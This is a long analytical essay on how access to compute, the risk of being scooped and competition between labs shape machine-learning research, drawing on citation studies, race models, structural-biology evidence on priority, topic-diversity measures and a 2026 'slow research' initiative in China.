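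Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 9,917 papers from Findings, where these conferences publish work that passed review but didn't get into the main programme. Ten times the capacity was associated with a gain of 4.6 percentile points, compared with 3.5 in the main programme, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result isn't limited to the main programme, but Findings papers also passed review, so the comparison doesn't remove the bias.

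Incomplete reporting is a second problem. Only 38.5% of the main-programme papers gave both the type and the number of their GPUs. Companies and universities seem about equally likely to report both, after Chen and colleagues adjust for year, conference and topic. Authors who use a company's model over the internet may report no GPUs, even though their experiments run on a great deal of the company's hardware.

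GPU capacity also differs from actual use. When the team checked 240 papers that reported GPUs, only 92 gave any information about the experiments' duration, the number of runs or the number of tokens processed. The GPU counts can also be misleading. Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors and, for 140 papers, could compare the reported number of GPUs with the number the respondents said they had used. The number used was higher than reported in 46% of cases and lower in 15%. Some respondents explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper.

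Errors in measuring hardware usually make its link with citations look weaker than it is, and selection by reviewers may do the same. Unmeasured differences in talent or reputation would make the link look stronger. The true effect of compute could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.5 points, and the published data don't show which.

### Compute and acceptance

To learn whether compute helps a paper get accepted, researchers need to see rejected papers. Of the eight conferences that Hao and colleagues studied, only ICLR releases them. The team compared just over 600 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers on foundation models with accepted ones. The rejected papers had fewer GPUs on average, less total computing speed and smaller teams. However, the distributions for the two groups were very similar. A few papers with very large clusters can raise an average a lot, so the difference in averages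 is weak evidence that an ordinary paper needs more hardware to be accepted.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because only about one in six papers in the whole collection reported a GPU count. At that rate, about 100 of the rejected papers would have one. Hao and colleagues also moved 123 rejected papers out of the comparison group because they had later appeared at another conference in the study. These were probably among the better rejected papers, so the remaining ones may be weaker than a typical rejected paper. The introduction links greater GPU access to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, but the data can support this only weakly for ICLR and not at all for the other seven, which have no rejected papers in the study.

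In Chen and colleagues' data, papers in the main programmes reported a median of four GPUs, while papers in Findings reported two. Median computing capacity differed less, at 455 TFLOP/s against 360. Larger experiments may help a borderline paper get into the main programme. But the medians are not adjusted for year or topic, and groups with more hardware may also write better papers for other reasons.

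Reviewers seem to care more about whether work is new and clear than about how much compute it used. Hao and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022 in which scores mainly followed reviewers' views of those two qualities. Some reviewers do ask for larger models, and most conferences let them decide what is reasonable. COLM, a language-modelling conference that began in 2024, instead reminds reviewers in its guidelines that most researchers have no large-scale compute. It accepts that some small-scale results will fail at larger scale, but asks the programme committee to take that risk.

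### The dispute over research without compute

In 2026 the machine-learning researcher Mengdi Wang said publicly that research without compute had become impossible. Pasquale Minervini, another machine-learning researcher, publicly replied that his own award-winning work had run overnight on one GPU.

*Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues, 2020) deals with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, often with many links missing. A typical question is which drugs interact with the proteins associated with a disease. Earlier systems learned to answer such questions by training on millions of generated examples. Arakelyan and colleagues trained a model only to predict single missing links. For the drug question, their system scores proteins by how likely they are to be linked to the disease, keeps the best candidates,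 scores drugs by how likely they are to be linked to those proteins, and combines the scores.

This system put a correct answer in its top three 68% of the time on one database, compared with 48% for the best earlier system. It trained on about 960,000 examples, while the earlier systems needed 65 million. The paper won one of eight outstanding paper awards at ICLR 2021, which accepted 860 papers, according to VU Amsterdam's *Outstanding Paper Award in ICLR 2021* (2021).

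The paper is a good example of an idea taking the place of compute. It gives no GPU count or total training time, but a single run of such a simple model could plausibly have taken one night. The whole project probably took longer, because the team tried at least twelve combinations of settings on each of three databases, or at least 36 runs.

The comparison with earlier systems may also have favoured the method more than it seemed to. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which Minervini co-authored, found that up to 98% of the questions of some types in the field's benchmarks reduce to simpler problems, such as predicting one link. That probably helped a system built to predict single links. The best systems did significantly worse on questions that could not be simplified. ICML also recognised this criticism, making the paper a spotlight,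 a distinction for the top 2.6%.

One award shows only that such success is possible. In Chen and colleagues' data, having ten times as many GPUs was associated with 1.7 times the odds of an award, though only 111 of the 5,357 papers in that analysis won one. Minervini's example also predates the rise in hardware that Wang presumably has in mind. The median capacity in 2020 was about a fourteenth of the median in 2025.

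Even so, Wang's claim is too strong for the years the data cover. In 2025, more than a third of the language-processing papers that gave a GPU count used one or two. But papers that used more compute are more likely to be among the most cited, so the data don't support the opposite claim that compute makes no difference. The data on acceptance are too limited to support either claim.

None of these studies covers 2026, when groups also use compute to run AI agents. If agents have changed research as much as Wang suggests, GPU counts from published papers may not show the change, because many agents run on hardware that authors don't report.

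## Estimating the chance of being beaten to a result

A small lab working on a topic it has the resources to study may still lose the credit if another group publishes first. Researchers call this scooping, and it happens on topics that need one GPU as well as topics that need a thousand. Before assigning a student to the topic, the lab can roughly estimate how likely it is to publish first and how much the work would be worth if it published second.

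### Why topics crowd

A topic is crowded when many groups are working towards nearly the same result. In machine learning this can happen within weeks of an important preprint. Suppose a team publishes a way to fine-tune language models with less compute. Thousands of people read the paper in the same week and think of similar next steps, such as trying the method on images, explaining why it works or finding a case where it fails. If the team has released its code, anyone can start the next day, and everyone is working to the same conference deadline.

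Large groups make it harder to find a next step that nobody else has taken. Suppose the preprint suggests twelve next steps and five other groups each pick some at random, one for each student they have to spare. If each group has two spare students, the chance that all five leave a particular step alone is (10/12)⁵, or 40%. If each has six, the chance is (6/12)⁵, or 3%. A group with twelve could take all the steps. Real groups mostly prefer the steps that look most promising, so the obvious ones will be more crowded than these figures suggest and the odd ones less.

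### Choosing projects by expected credit

Some crowding is useful, because one group may succeed where another fails. It is less clear whether researchers who want credit will spread themselves sensibly across projects. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a community with two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. If everyone used the method more likely to work, nobody would try the other.

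A prize for the first to succeed changes this. Suppose the better method has a 60% chance of working with ten people on it, so each of them has a 6% chance of the prize. If one person working alone on the other method would have a 10% chance, one of the ten would do better by switching. Kitcher concluded that wanting credit can lead to a better division of work than wanting the truth, even though it sounds like a worse motive.

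Estimating the chance of being beaten may still leave too many people on the most attractive project. Kleinberg and Oren's *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (2011) models researchers who choose among projects of different importance and difficulty, each picking the one that offers them the most credit. In the basic version, everyone who succeeds at a project shares the credit equally.

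Suppose two researchers each choose between project A, worth 10, and project B, worth 6, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding at either. If both choose A, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, so the community can expect 7.5 and each researcher 3.75. If one moves to B, the community can expect 5 + 3 = 8, but the researcher who moves can expect only 3, so both stay on A.

The second researcher on A can expect 3.75 in credit but adds only 2.5 to what the community can expect. The other 1.25 is credit lost by the first researcher, who could have expected 5 alone. With these odds, if B is worth between 5 and 7.5, both researchers will choose A even though the community would do better with one of them on B. If B is worth less than 5, the community does best with both on A, and if it is worth more than 7.5, one of them will choose B anyway.

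Kleinberg and Oren show that sharing credit equally generally leads to a worse choice of projects than the community could have, and that allocating credit unfairly can correct this, either by rewarding B beyond its importance or by favouring one of the researchers. If the better-known researcher received all the credit for A whenever both succeeded, the other could expect only 2.5 from A and would choose B. The field would gain, but the lesser-known researcher, who in machine learning will often be from the small lab, would end up with 3 instead of 3.75.

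### A simple race model

These examples leave out speed, which matters when most of the credit goes to whoever finishes first. The simplest way to include it is to assume that each group finishes at a constant rate. A group that needs 12 months on average has a rate of 1/12 per month, whatever it has done so far. Economists built models of patent races on this assumption around 1980, as Hill and Stein (2025) explain in *Race to the Bottom*. It leads to a short formula:

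chance of being first = the lab's rate ÷ the sum of all the groups' rates

Suppose a lab that needs 12 months is considering topic A, where five other groups need 8 months each. Its chance of being first is (1/12) ÷ (1/12 + 5/8), or 12%. On topic B, with one equally fast rival, its chance would be 50%.

Now suppose that the first paper on A is worth 10 and the first paper on B is worth 6. A group that comes second still gets something, so the lab's expected reward is:

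value × [chance of being first + chance of not being first × runner-up's share]

The runner-up's share is what a later paper earns as a fraction of what the lab would have earned by winning. The best choice depends on it:

| Runner-up's share | Expected reward on A | Expected reward on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 31% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 40% | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 5.4 |

The lab should choose A if the runner-up's share is above about 31%, and B if it is below. At 40%, A is the better choice even though the lab would lose that race about seven times out of eight.

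### Which assumptions fail

The constant rate is the least realistic part of the model because it makes a group as likely to finish in its first week as in its fortieth. With six groups working on A, the first would finish after about six weeks on average, even though each group alone would take at least eight months on average.

Real projects have stages that must be done in order, so now suppose that every project has four stages of equal average length, each finishing at a constant rate. Good and bad luck then partly cancel out over the stages, which favours the faster groups. The lab's chance on A falls from 12% to about 6%, and the share at which it should switch topics rises from 31% to about 37%.

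A constant rate also means that a head start doesn't improve a lab's chance of winning. If the project is instead modeled as four stages, a lab that has finished two of them when an equally fast rival begins will win 81% of the time. That advantage is a good reason to continue with an idea the lab had months before a preprint made it obvious.

The lab usually doesn't know how many rivals it has. If the number of equally fast rivals follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent events) with an average of two, the lab comes first 43% of the time. With exactly two rivals, it would come first 33% of the time. The first figure is higher because sometimes nobody else is working on the topic.

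Other simplifications favour the crowded topic. The formula gives the same reward to every group that isn't first, but a sixth paper on the same result is probably worth much less than a second. Even with constant rates, the lab would come last of the six on topic A more than a quarter of the time. The formula also assumes that the lab always finishes, but it may abandon a scooped project, which brings no reward but frees the student for other work.

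### What the runner-up keeps

The best evidence on the runner-up's share comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing a structure, they must deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public database. The database keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually two to six months later, so two teams can finish the same protein without knowing about each other. It also releases unpublished structures after a year, which makes abandoned projects visible.

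*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identifies 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a second team had already deposited its structure when the first team's became public. These races involved about 5% of all projects. The paper compares the teams within each race, adjusting for differences such as experience, earlier output and university rank.

| Outcome | Winning projects | Estimated effect of losing |
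|---|---|---|
| Published | 88% | 2.6 points lower |
| In a top-ten journal | 32% | 6.2 points lower |
| Citations in five years | 29 on average | 21% fewer |
| Among the most-cited tenth | 15% | 3.6 points lower |

Losing clearly hurts, but much less than economists assume when they model science as a winner-take-all race. Hill and Stein find that the runner-up gets 21% fewer citations than the winner, which they also express as a 56–44 split of the two papers' combined citations. The race model uses the runner-up's citations as a share of the winner's, which is 79%. At that share, topic A is a much better choice.

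Structural biologists expect far worse outcomes than those measured. In a survey by Hill and Stein, 822 of them estimated the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27% on average. The rate in the database was 3%, or 8% for projects like the promising one in the question. They also thought a scooped paper had a 67% chance of publication and, if published, would get 41 citations for every 100 that the winner got. These two estimates imply a runner-up's share of about 27%, which is low enough to make B the better choice. A lab that shared these beliefs would therefore avoid a topic that it should enter based on the measured share.

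Only 9% of those invited answered the survey, and the most worried may have been the most likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein. Even so, the gap between 27% and 79% is very large.

### When a small lab would keep less

The 79% applies to teams that had already finished, not to labs that find a rival's paper halfway through a project. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their data but not deposited a structure when the winner's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after depositing. They included more structures in their papers and wrote more about what the protein does. They were also more likely to use a technique that starts from a known structure, so they seem to have used the winner's work.

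Their papers had 28% fewer citations than the winners', which gives a share of 72%. But this leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything. If abandoned projects count for nothing, the lab's share is 72% multiplied by its chance of carrying on after being scooped. In the original example, topic A stops being the better choice if the lab would finish fewer than about 43% of its scooped projects. A professor can probably judge how many the lab would finish better than how many rivals it has.

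Scooped structures published within about a month of the winning paper had no fewer citations, while those published around eight months later had about half as many. The slower teams may have differed in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole gap. Still, a lab that has nearly finished has good reason to publish at once, unless it can add something that changes what the paper is about.

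Reputation also affects what share of the citations a small lab would get. Hill and Stein predicted each team's citations from its earlier record and its university, then used the predictions to divide teams into better-known and lesser-known halves. When a better-known team beat a lesser-known one, it received 65% of the pair's citations, compared with 46% for a lesser-known team that beat a better-known one. The quality of the structures didn't explain the difference. A lesser-known lab therefore gains less from winning than the race model assumes, although it doesn't necessarily lose a larger fraction by coming second.

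Students have more at stake than their professors. Among scientists within seven years of their first publication, those who lost a race were 12% less likely than winners to publish another biomedical paper in the following five years. Their later work also received 34% fewer citations, compared with 16% fewer for more experienced scientists. By ten years the estimates were smaller and less certain. A professor may reasonably accept a risky race as one project among several, but that project may be the main result of the student's doctorate.

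### Whether larger teams win

In Hill and Stein's races, winning projects had 7.1 authors on average and losing ones 7.2, whereas we would expect winning teams to be larger if more people made a team faster. Senior authors on winning and losing teams had also published similar numbers of papers on protein structures in the previous five years, about 13 each. Teams from the world's top 50 universities won slightly more often, making up 28% of winners and 22% of losers.

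This is somewhat encouraging for a small lab, but the sample contains only close races. It excludes any large group that finished a year before anyone else and any small lab that never started because it expected to lose. The number of authors on a paper is also a poor measure of how many students the professor has.

A large group can also compete for many results at once, while a small lab may spend a year on one. Even if the large group beats its competitors to no larger a share of results than the small lab does, only the small lab can lose a year's work to a single preprint.

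### How rivals change their pace

The race model treats each group's speed as fixed, but researchers may hurry when they expect competition. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, a researcher who works longer gets a better result but is more likely to be beaten to publication. Promising projects attract more people, so researchers spend less time on the projects that matter most.

To test this, they used 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the database. They predicted each structure's citations from facts available before anyone had solved it, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared promising projects, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

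Promising projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end in a race, up from about 6%. Researchers took about two and a half months less to go from collecting data to depositing the structures. The structures also scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on a combined measure of technical quality, which is based on how detailed the data were and how well the proposed shape fitted them, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

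Important proteins might be harder to solve. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded consortia whose job was to solve a wide range of proteins. These consortia published papers on only 19% of their structures, so they had less reason to race, and they took slightly longer over promising proteins. The quality of their structures still fell for those proteins, but by less. The difference between the consortia and other researchers suggests that competition accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations. This estimate may be too low, because the consortia probably cared a little about being first too.

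They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told to imagine a project headed for a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for a middling journal. Those told that a rival was likely said they would spend 11 months finishing, and those told a rival was unlikely said 17 months. A wider version of the experiment drew 8,237 responses across ten fields, including structural biology, ecology and optics, and the effects were mostly in the same direction. None of the fields was computer science, and people don't always do what they say they would.

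A small lab is at risk because its rivals can speed up and it can't. If the five groups on topic A each cut their time by a third while the lab waits for GPUs, its chance of being first falls from 12% to 8%. If everyone speeds up by the same proportion, its chance stays at 12%, but the papers may be worse.

### Evidence from machine learning

Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, applied the same idea to open-weight models, using data from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. When a company releases a popular model there, developers fine-tune or alter it and upload their own versions. They studied 66,935 of these derived models, built on 805 original models from 2024, with each derived model released within a year of its original. They measured recognition by the number of likes.

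Later releases received fewer likes, an estimated 10% fewer for a delay of roughly 100 days. Models released in a crowded week also received fewer likes, roughly 5% fewer for each doubling in the number of models derived from the same original and released that week. The link with delay appeared in 11 of the 12 monthly groups, and the link with crowding in 10.

The result on delay is weak evidence that being first matters. Liu and colleagues collected all the like counts on one day in February 2026 and compared models whose originals had come out in the same month. In such a group, a model released 100 days later also had about 100 fewer days to gain likes. They adjusted for downloads, but downloads may also depend on early release, which makes the estimate harder to interpret.

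The result on crowding is more convincing, though two models derived from the same original may have different purposes, and a version for medical questions doesn't scoop one for writing code. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that likes measure attention more than technical quality, so the study can't show whether hurried models are worse. The result does fit the simpler idea that similar releases in the same week compete for attention.

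### How far structural biology carries over

Nobody seems to have measured the runner-up's share for machine-learning papers. The 79% from structural biology is the best available starting point, but there are reasons to adjust it both up and down.

Preprints change when researchers learn that they have been beaten. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication. A machine-learning lab can post a preprint within days of finishing, which leaves rivals much less time to publish first. But rivals can also post early, so a lab is more likely to discover a competing paper while its own experiments are still running. The figures for unfinished projects are therefore probably the better guide, though they depend heavily on how often a lab would abandon a project after being beaten. Few machine-learning labs could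 spend another 1.4 years improving a scooped paper, because research on the topic might have moved on by then.

Results in machine learning are also less discrete than in structural biology, where a protein has one shape to find and a second team that finds it mostly confirms the first. Two papers on making fine-tuning more efficient may use different methods and test them on different data, so the second still contributes something new. Hill and Stein suggest that being beaten may do more harm in structural biology than in economics for this reason. But benchmarks make it easy to rank machine-learning papers that would otherwise be hard to compare. A second paper with a lower score may be almost impossible to publish, while one with a higher score may take most of the credit from the first, so compute can matter more than publishing first.

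Publication rules may reduce the loss from being scooped. Nearly three-quarters of the citation penalty in Hill and Stein's data came from publishing in a less prominent journal. Of the scooped papers that did appear in top journals, 90% were already under review when the winner's structure came out. Many machine-learning conferences tell reviewers not to hold very recent papers against a submission, which should protect a lab that finishes within weeks of its rival but doesn't help one that finishes six months later.

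The finding that promising projects attract more rivals probably applies well to machine learning. Hill and Stein expect it to hold where researchers agree in advance on which projects are promising, and machine-learning researchers often do, since they read the same preprints and compare results on the same benchmarks. The finding on quality depends on whether more time produces better work, which seems likely for careful comparisons of methods but less likely for ideas that work within a week if they work at all.

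Because the runner-up's share is so uncertain, a lab can try a pessimistic value and see how many rivals it could tolerate. If the runner-up's share is 20%, topic B is worth 3.6, while topic A is worth 4.0 with two of the faster rivals and about 3.5 with three. The lab doesn't need an exact count to choose between the topics, but it needs to know whether it faces a couple of groups or half a dozen.

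## How competition changes what papers contain

A lab that expects rivals may change its topic, skip the experiments that would explain a result, or drop a project because it could fail. Hill and Stein measured one effect of competition in structural biology, where teams working on promising proteins finished sooner and produced poorer structures. Nobody seems to have made an equally careful measurement in machine learning. The evidence there comes from long-standing complaints, a few interviews and some large counts of topics and citations, and much of it could reflect the field's growth as easily as rivalry.

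### Scores without explanations

A lab in a race has reason to publish a higher benchmark score and leave the explanation to others, because a rival could post a similar score while the lab investigates. Suppose a lab changes four things about how it trains a model, and the score goes up. To find out which change mattered, it can run an ablation study, retraining the model with a different change left out each time. With the old method and the full new one for comparison, that makes six set-ups, or thirty runs at five runs each. On four A100s, thirty runs take about a week for a model with 300 million parameters and twelve weeks for one with 1 billion.

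Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that this happened too often. One of their examples is a series of new network designs for language modelling, each published with a better score than the last. Other researchers later showed that the gains came from better tuning of the training settings, and that with equal tuning the best design was the LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997. Another is a benchmark meant to test whether programs could understand news articles. Closer study showed that 73% of its questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several.

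Lipton and Steinhardt call their account of the causes speculative. As the field grew after 2012, each reviewer had more papers to read and fewer reviewers had much experience. Most conferences also review a paper only once, so a reviewer who rejects a paper with strong results but a weak explanation can't be sure that the authors will fix the explanation. The press and investors also reward striking claims. None of these causes requires two labs to race for the same result. Similar complaints also predate the field's growth. Drew McDermott accused AI researchers of abandoning self-discipline in 1976, and a 2009 study of search technology found years of papers that beat the same weak baselines without producing cumulative gains.

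The best argument for publishing before testing each technique separately comes from AlexNet. Its 2012 paper combined several techniques without ablations, and researchers later found that some were unnecessary. But the result was so important, and the runs so expensive, that waiting for the ablations might have done the field more harm than good. Some early readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper argued more broadly that fast, noisy research may produce more progress overall than slow, careful research.

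Lipton and Steinhardt accept the point for exceptional results, but reply that the extra checks often take only a few days and that careful studies of how to train deep networks helped the field succeed. Their reply is convincing for small models, where the thirty runs take a week. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same runs would take more than eleven years on four A100s, so only a large group could do the ablations.

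More recently, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox* about leaderboards, the public rankings of language models by benchmark score or users' votes. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected a comparison with the best current models. The two in human–computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Papers on human–computer interaction can use older models, while work on systems and privacy depends more on formal guarantees, such as a proof that a method protects private data. One participant said that reviewers sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used a larger model, although academics couldn't afford the computing power.

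Eight interviews can't show how common any of this is. Five of the participants were doctoral students, and the team recruited them through one Canadian university and personal contacts. The interviewer, a master's student in language processing, knew some of the participants and analysed all the transcripts himself. Still, the contrast between subfields suggests that competition alone doesn't create the demand for top scores, since researchers in human–computer interaction also compete for places at selective conferences. The habit of ranking papers on shared tests probably matters more.

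High benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to how well a model works in practice. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), a paper in favour of publishing failed experiments, cites a review of 2,212 studies that used machine learning to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. The reviewers closely examined the 62 most promising studies and found that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

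### Safe projects and unpublished failures

Karl and colleagues define a negative result as a failure to show that a method performs significantly better than existing ones. A paper reporting that a new method failed is hard to publish. It is easier to publish a paper showing that an established method fails in some important way, and a few of these have been very influential. For instance, a 1994 study of why some networks couldn't learn long-range patterns led to the LSTM.

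If failed projects don't lead to papers, a student who needs papers has reason to avoid projects that might fail. Suppose a student has time for four projects and needs two publications to graduate. With safe projects that each have an 80% chance of success, the student has a 97% chance of getting at least two papers. With bold projects that each have a 20% chance of success, that falls to 18%. The student will probably choose the safe projects, even if a bold success would be worth ten times as much to the field. But if half the failed bold projects also led to a paper, the student would have an 82% chance of getting two, and the bold projects would be a reasonable risk.

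Unpublished failures also waste other people's time. If nobody reports that an attractive idea doesn't work, group after group may spend a month and part of its GPU budget finding out. When two groups find the same good idea, by contrast, the field gets two similar papers, as it did with GoogLeNet and VGG, image-recognition networks that separate teams developed in parallel.

Competition could make this secrecy worse, because rivals can learn from a published failure which approach to avoid. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model in which researchers and society prefer negative results to be published only when competition isn't too fierce, which rules out winner-take-all races. If runners-up typically get as much credit as Hill and Stein found in structural biology, many scientific races aren't that fierce. Researchers may still not publish their failures if they expect to lose nearly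 all the credit by coming second. But in machine learning, it may be enough that reviewers reject papers on negative results, so researchers stop writing them.

Karl and colleagues conjecture that researchers avoid many bold projects, but they offer no count. A good objection to their argument is that a method may fail because of a bug or poor tuning, so one failure is weak evidence against the idea. They reply that lucky settings and carefully chosen data sets can produce a success just as easily. That is true, but a failure usually has more possible explanations, and ruling them out takes runs that a small lab may not be able to afford.

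One proposal would help with the incentives by having reviewers judge the question and the experimental design before seeing the results, then check the finished paper for soundness. A lab could then attempt something risky knowing that a well-designed failure might still be published.

### Whether topics have narrowed

If every lab prefers safe projects on promising topics, the field may become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, using arXiv papers posted up to August 2020. They selected AI papers by category and vocabulary, then used an algorithm to group words into topics based on which ones appear in the same abstracts. This produced 750 topics, and they discarded those too common or too vague to be informative.

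They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics. Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each has. The Rao–Stirling index combines the two:

diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of one topic × share of the other × distance between them)

The distance between two topics is large when they rarely appear in the same paper. If the distance is 0.9, a field split evenly between the two topics scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. The score falls to 0.081 if one topic takes 90% of the papers, and to 0.05 if the split stays even but the distance shrinks to 0.2.

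Balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another way of identifying AI papers, another topic algorithm and an equal number of papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, though some versions showed a decline. AI research had therefore mostly stopped becoming more varied by 2020, which is a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests.

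In samples of equal size from after 2015, papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. A comparison of 188 organisations that published a lot on AI is more informative about large groups. Those with the narrowest range of topics relative to how much they published included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Some smaller universities outside the United States appeared broader. The margins of error for single organisations are very wide, but the pattern suggests that the field depends on its less famous groups for some of its variety.

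Language models have since become a much more common topic. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of all papers, up from less than 4% in 2022. At ACL, the number of papers on some older problems, such as working out which words in a text refer to the same person, levelled off or fell.

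However, the five conferences grew so much that the number of papers without that keyword also nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. Most other topics now make up a smaller share of papers, but they have not necessarily lost researchers. The keyword also covers very different work, since a paper on translation and a paper on medical records may both use a language model. Research on language models has also introduced new subjects, such as systems that look up documents before they answer.

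Some of the increase in language-model papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR probably comes from language researchers who changed conferences without changing topics. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), ACL and its sister conferences published about 80% of the papers by active language-processing researchers until 2020, but 63% in 2025. The share going to general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%.

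Studies also disagree about which topics are shrinking. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) lists graph learning and offline reinforcement learning (learning to act from recorded data) among the topics with fewer papers in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021. Khanbayov and Kurban find growth in both, with offline reinforcement learning reaching 1.6 times its 2022 level. A lab should therefore be cautious about abandoning a topic, or entering one that looks empty, because of a single chart.

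In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how similar papers were without sorting them into topics. For each year from 2015 to 2025, they drew random pairs of papers from the same discipline and compared how often each paper used each word. The Jensen–Shannon distance they used is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the papers have no words in common. The average distance hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell at an almost constant rate, slowing slightly after 2021.

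This is compatible with the levelling off that Klinger and colleagues found, because Bekkerman and colleagues studied all of computer science. As AI takes up more of the discipline, two randomly chosen papers become more alike even if AI research stays just as varied. Shared formats may also contribute to the similarity. The share of computer-science papers that follow the same seven-section outline rose from 1% to 19%. In biomedicine, the team found that standard publishing text caused most of an apparent narrowing.

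Competition may explain part of the trend toward deep learning. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model in which rivals crowd into the areas with the highest apparent returns and leave other problems unsolved, much as both researchers chose project A in Kleinberg and Oren's model. But deep learning also worked very well, and it suited GPUs that the video-game industry had already paid to develop, so many researchers would have moved to it even without rivals.

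### New ideas in very large fields

A field can also become too large for its members to follow. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this slows progress in two ways. Readers with too many papers to read judge new work by its connection to work they already know, so authors stay close to famous papers. When many new ideas appear at once, they also compete for attention before any one can gain a following.

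They tested the argument on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects, measuring each subject's size by the number of papers published in it per year. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, while the bottom half's share fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

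The most-cited papers also change less in large fields. Chu and Evans correlated each year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's, where a correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the same study, disruptive papers, which later authors tend to cite without citing the earlier work behind them, made up 49% of papers in the smaller field and 13% in the larger.

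Fields usually grow as they get older, and an old field may have a settled list of classics whatever its size. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare each subject with itself over time and adjust for the year. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the correlation by 0.09, so growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would raise it by about 0.18, much less than the 0.49 in the simpler comparison. Size still seems to matter, but the headline figures probably exaggerate its effect.

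Researchers also disagree about whether citations are becoming more concentrated, as *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (2023) explains. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) found that citations had become more widely spread. However, it counted only citations from a paper's first two or five years, which leaves out the citations that classic papers continue to receive after that. Early citations could be spreading more evenly among new papers while classics receive a growing share of all citations.

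Machine learning may be a partial exception. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls the argument very plausible but predicts that new tools will spread quickly if individuals or small labs can test them, and gives deep learning as an example. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, also fit this pattern. Khanbayov and Kurban count about 128 papers on them in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025.

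Chu and Evans found that papers that become famous in very large fields usually do so within a year, so rapid successes don't contradict them. They worry about ideas that need longer. Researchers had introduced many of the main ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, decades before computers were fast enough for them. A small lab may improve an unfamiliar idea's chances by making it possible for anyone to try it on one GPU in an afternoon, but it can't do this for a theory that takes months to appreciate.

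### Students and the number of papers

Competition between students also affects what they write. On 16 October 2026, Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and more than 100 other academics in computing and AI launched a "slow research" initiative that asked professors not to judge applicants for graduate study by how many papers they had published. Hou Huijing (侯慧静, 2026) reported the response for *China Science Daily* in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* ("A 'slow research' initiative and a group of undergraduates who can't slow down").

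Han interviewed an undergraduate who had just started third year and already had a first-author paper under review at ICLR. The student couldn't clearly explain what problem the paper addressed or what was new about it. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the undergraduate had run the experiments in two months. Classmates had already submitted papers, and the student had heard that doctoral programmes in Hong Kong required three papers at top venues. Han also compared two students who had joined his group and found that the one with no publications did well while the one with several was average.

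Many people welcomed the initiative at first. Then students noticed that some of the professors who had signed it had rejected them or published a great many papers themselves. Some accused the signatories of shutting others out after succeeding themselves. One applicant asked whether anyone could do solid work given the time available, the other applicants and the professors.

The students have good reason to rush. A full project, from reading the literature to acceptance, can take a year, and students need results before selection begins in the summer after their third year. One successful applicant told Hou that he wrote to more than 300 professors and then worked remotely for six research groups at once. Another had applied to a group that shortlisted more than 200 students. An applicant who slows down alone falls behind the others, so the initiative can work only if many professors change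 what they reward and students believe the professors have changed.

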